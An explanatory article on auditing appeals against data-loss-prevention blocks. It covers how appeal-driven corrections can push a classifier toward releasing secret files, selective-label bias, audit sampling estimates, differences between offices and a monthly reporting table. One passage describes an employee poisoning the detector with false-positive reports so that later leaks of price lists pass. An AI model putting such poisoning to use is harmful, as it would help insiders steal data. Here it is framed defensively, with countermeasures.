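The three-term pricing classifier shows the side effect. Suppose it wrongly blocks a public handbook that contains "unit price", "discount tier" and "confidential", with a sum of 2.3. The starting value of −2.0 counts as a fourth weight, so |x|² is 4. To lower the sum to −1, the correction subtracts 3.3/4, or about 0.83, from each weight, and the handbook's score falls to 0.27. But the score of a secret price list with the same three terms plus "target margin", with an invented weight of 0.8, also falls, from 0.96 to 0.45. That is below the threshold of 0.80, so the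 classifier no longer blocks it.

Raff and colleagues presented the 58 harmless files in 200 random orders. With corrections, the model's error rate on them fell from 58.6% to 4.3%, or about two and a half mistakes per run. But at the original threshold, the model caught only 28% of the malicious files in a much larger test, down from 58%. False alarms in that test had also become far rarer, so the researchers could lower the threshold until the false-alarm rate returned to its original 0.1%. The model then caught 58% of the malicious files again and still classified all 58 harmless files correctly.

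Resetting the threshold required a large collection of files with known labels. A company without one might see the complaints stop and never notice that detection had worsened. The correctable model also detected less than the original production model, which caught 99.65% of malicious files at about the same false-alarm rate, although it flagged all 58 harmless ones. Raff and colleagues would keep the original until a customer runs into such a file and then switch, because a customer with too many false alarms may turn off protection completely. These percentages are for macros and don't carry over to DLP, but corrections from appeals would also all push a classifier towards releasing files.

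### Who appeals, and who doesn't

Appeals don't reveal files that the software should have blocked but let through, because nobody appeals to report them. As on online platforms, appeals also come only from people who choose to make them. Statisticians call this a selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it as trying to estimate P(Y | X) when only P(Y | X, D = 1) is observed, where Y is the outcome, X is the information the model has about a case, and D is the human decision that determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A company wants to know how often its DLP blocks are wrong, but it finds out only for the blocks that people appeal.

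Medicine has the same difficulty. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares it with verification bias, which arises when doctors judge a cheaper test using only the patients selected for the definitive one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives examples of the problem in other fields, including content moderation and financial auditing.

The appeal form affects which appeals people complete. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) added extra steps for some of the people appealing to a team of online moderators. The moderators granted 42 appeals with the extra steps and 48 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. People with a low predicted chance of success were less likely to finish the steps. A company that lengthens its form could therefore see its overturn rate rise even if its software makes as many mistakes as before.

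### An audit of the other blocks

Suppose a smaller company blocks 4,000 transfers in a month. Senders appeal 200 of the blocks and reviewers overturn 120. The overturn rate is therefore 60%, and 3% of all blocks are overturned, but neither figure is the software's error rate.

The 120 reversals do provide a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, develop this argument for content moderation on online platforms, as theory without a test on data. If R is the number of reversals, F the number of wrong decisions, and ε the share of reversals that weren't genuine corrections, then

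F ≥ (1 − ε)R

This minimum is less informative when few people appeal, but it still holds. If the company had promised that no more than 2% of its blocks, or 80, would be wrong, the 120 reversals would show that it had broken the promise, unless at least 40 of the reversed blocks had been correct.

The argument requires the company to count each reversal in the month of the block, even if the appeal comes later, and to define "wrong" consistently. Agarwal and colleagues exclude reversals based on new evidence, but in DLP the new evidence is often the supply contract. The argument still works if "wrong" means that the company would have allowed the transfer had it known all the facts, but not if it means that the classifier misclassified the file, because it classified the analyst's prices correctly.

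To estimate the total, the company has to check blocks that nobody appealed. It draws 400 at random from the other 3,800 and finds that 80, or 20%, were wrong. That implies about 760 wrong blocks among the 3,800. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) ≈ 0.039

so the true share is probably between 16% and 24%, or roughly 610 to 910 blocks. Adding the 120 from appeals gives about 880 wrong blocks, 22% of the total. Appeals caught only 14% of them.

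The margin of error accounts for sampling error but not for the auditors' own mistakes. If auditors wrongly clear 5% of the correct blocks and miss 10% of the wrong ones, a result of 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 18%, or some 670 blocks. Auditors also start with less evidence than appeal reviewers, because the sender never explained the transfer. They should therefore ask the sender the four questions on the appeal form. At 12 minutes each, 400 checks take 80 hours.

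### Leaks that never appear

Even a perfect audit of blocks can't find a leak that the software missed. Checking released transfers at random is slow because leaks are rare. The larger invented company released 197,822 transfers a day, of which 20 were prohibited. A random sample of 400 would contain none of the 20 about 96% of the time. Finding none would show only that the rate of missed leaks was probably below 0.75%, which still allows nearly 1,500 a day.

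The company can search where leaks are more likely, such as among files that score between 0.60 and the threshold of 0.80, but the result applies only to those files. It can also send invented secret files through the system and count how many get out, although staff tend to invent the kinds of secret they already expect. Finally, it can count confirmed leaks that colleagues or recipients report. Agarwal and colleagues treat this count as a minimum, as they do with granted appeals.

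### Bad reasons in the training data

A granted appeal can produce a wrong label. The sender may misremember what a contract allows or invent a reason. If the reviewer believes the sender and the company stores the file as "not sensitive", the detector learns the wrong label. The danger is greatest with products that release a file as soon as its sender calls the block a false positive, because the sender benefits from that label. An employee who plans to steal price lists could first report a few harmless ones as false positives, which would lower the software's confidence that similar text is sensitive.

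An employer should keep justifications out of the training data until a reviewer has confirmed the facts. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a second review of a sample of granted appeals, by someone who doesn't know the original result. If 10% of the 120 reversals prove to be mistakes, the minimum falls to 108. The employer should also record where each label came from, so that it can remove everything a dishonest employee contributed.

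Software can catch some bad corrections before they take effect. Raff and colleagues summarised their training data as 1,024 clusters and estimated how much each correction would reduce accuracy across them. When they deliberately swapped the labels on some files, the estimates closely followed the actual loss of accuracy. A small, well-chosen false correction might still get through, because a check on overall accuracy is designed to detect large changes.

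### Differences between departments and languages

Very different problems can produce the same overturn rate. Suppose the company with 4,000 blocks has English-speaking offices and one office in Portugal. The table splits the earlier figures between them.

| | English-speaking offices | Portuguese office |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 190 | 10 |
| Overturned | 114 (60%) | 6 (60%) |
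| Wrong blocks in the audit | 38 of 296 | 42 of 104 |
| Estimated share of all blocks that were wrong | 16% | 41% |
| Share of wrong blocks that appeals caught | 24% | 1.5% |

If the company used appeals to decide what to fix first, it would start with the English-speaking offices, which sent 19 times as many appeals. The Portuguese staff may not know about the process, or may have to write their appeals in English. The audit of their blocks is small, so the share of wrong blocks among those they didn't appeal could be from about 31% to 50%, but even the low end is much higher than the English figure.

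Retraining may not help an office that works in Portuguese, because Microsoft supports custom classifiers only in English. The office may need patterns, exact lists of values or a narrower rule instead. Departments can also differ in how readily they appeal. A sales team with a persistent manager may get its threshold changed in a week, while new employees in another department accept every block. The audit should therefore include enough blocks from each group to estimate that group's error rate separately.

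### What to report

A short monthly report could contain these measures, with figures from the invented company where the example supplies them.

| Measure | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | 5% | How many blocks people challenge | Whether the others agreed, gave up or found a way around the block |
| Overturn rate | 60% | How often reviewers reverse the blocks that people appeal | How often blocks are wrong |
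| Reversals as a share of all blocks | 3% | The minimum share of wrong blocks, if the reversals are genuine | The maximum |
| Audited error rate | 22%, probably 18–26% | How often blocks are wrong, if the auditors judge well | How many leaks the software missed |
| Share of wrong blocks that appeals caught | 14% | How much of the problem appeals correct | Why the other senders didn't appeal |
| Time to a decision, including the slowest 10% | – | How long people who appeal have to wait | The cost to people who never appealed |
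| Repeat blocks after a release | – | Whether anyone fixed the cause | Whether the fix made the software miss something else |
| Confirmed leaks | – | The minimum number of missed leaks | The total |

The company should set its targets before the month begins, so that nobody can choose one that fits the results. It should also be careful about rewarding low overturn or appeal rates, because staff can reduce overturns by refusing good appeals and reduce appeals by making the form harder to find. The audited error rate is harder to manipulate, provided that someone outside the DLP team draws the sample.
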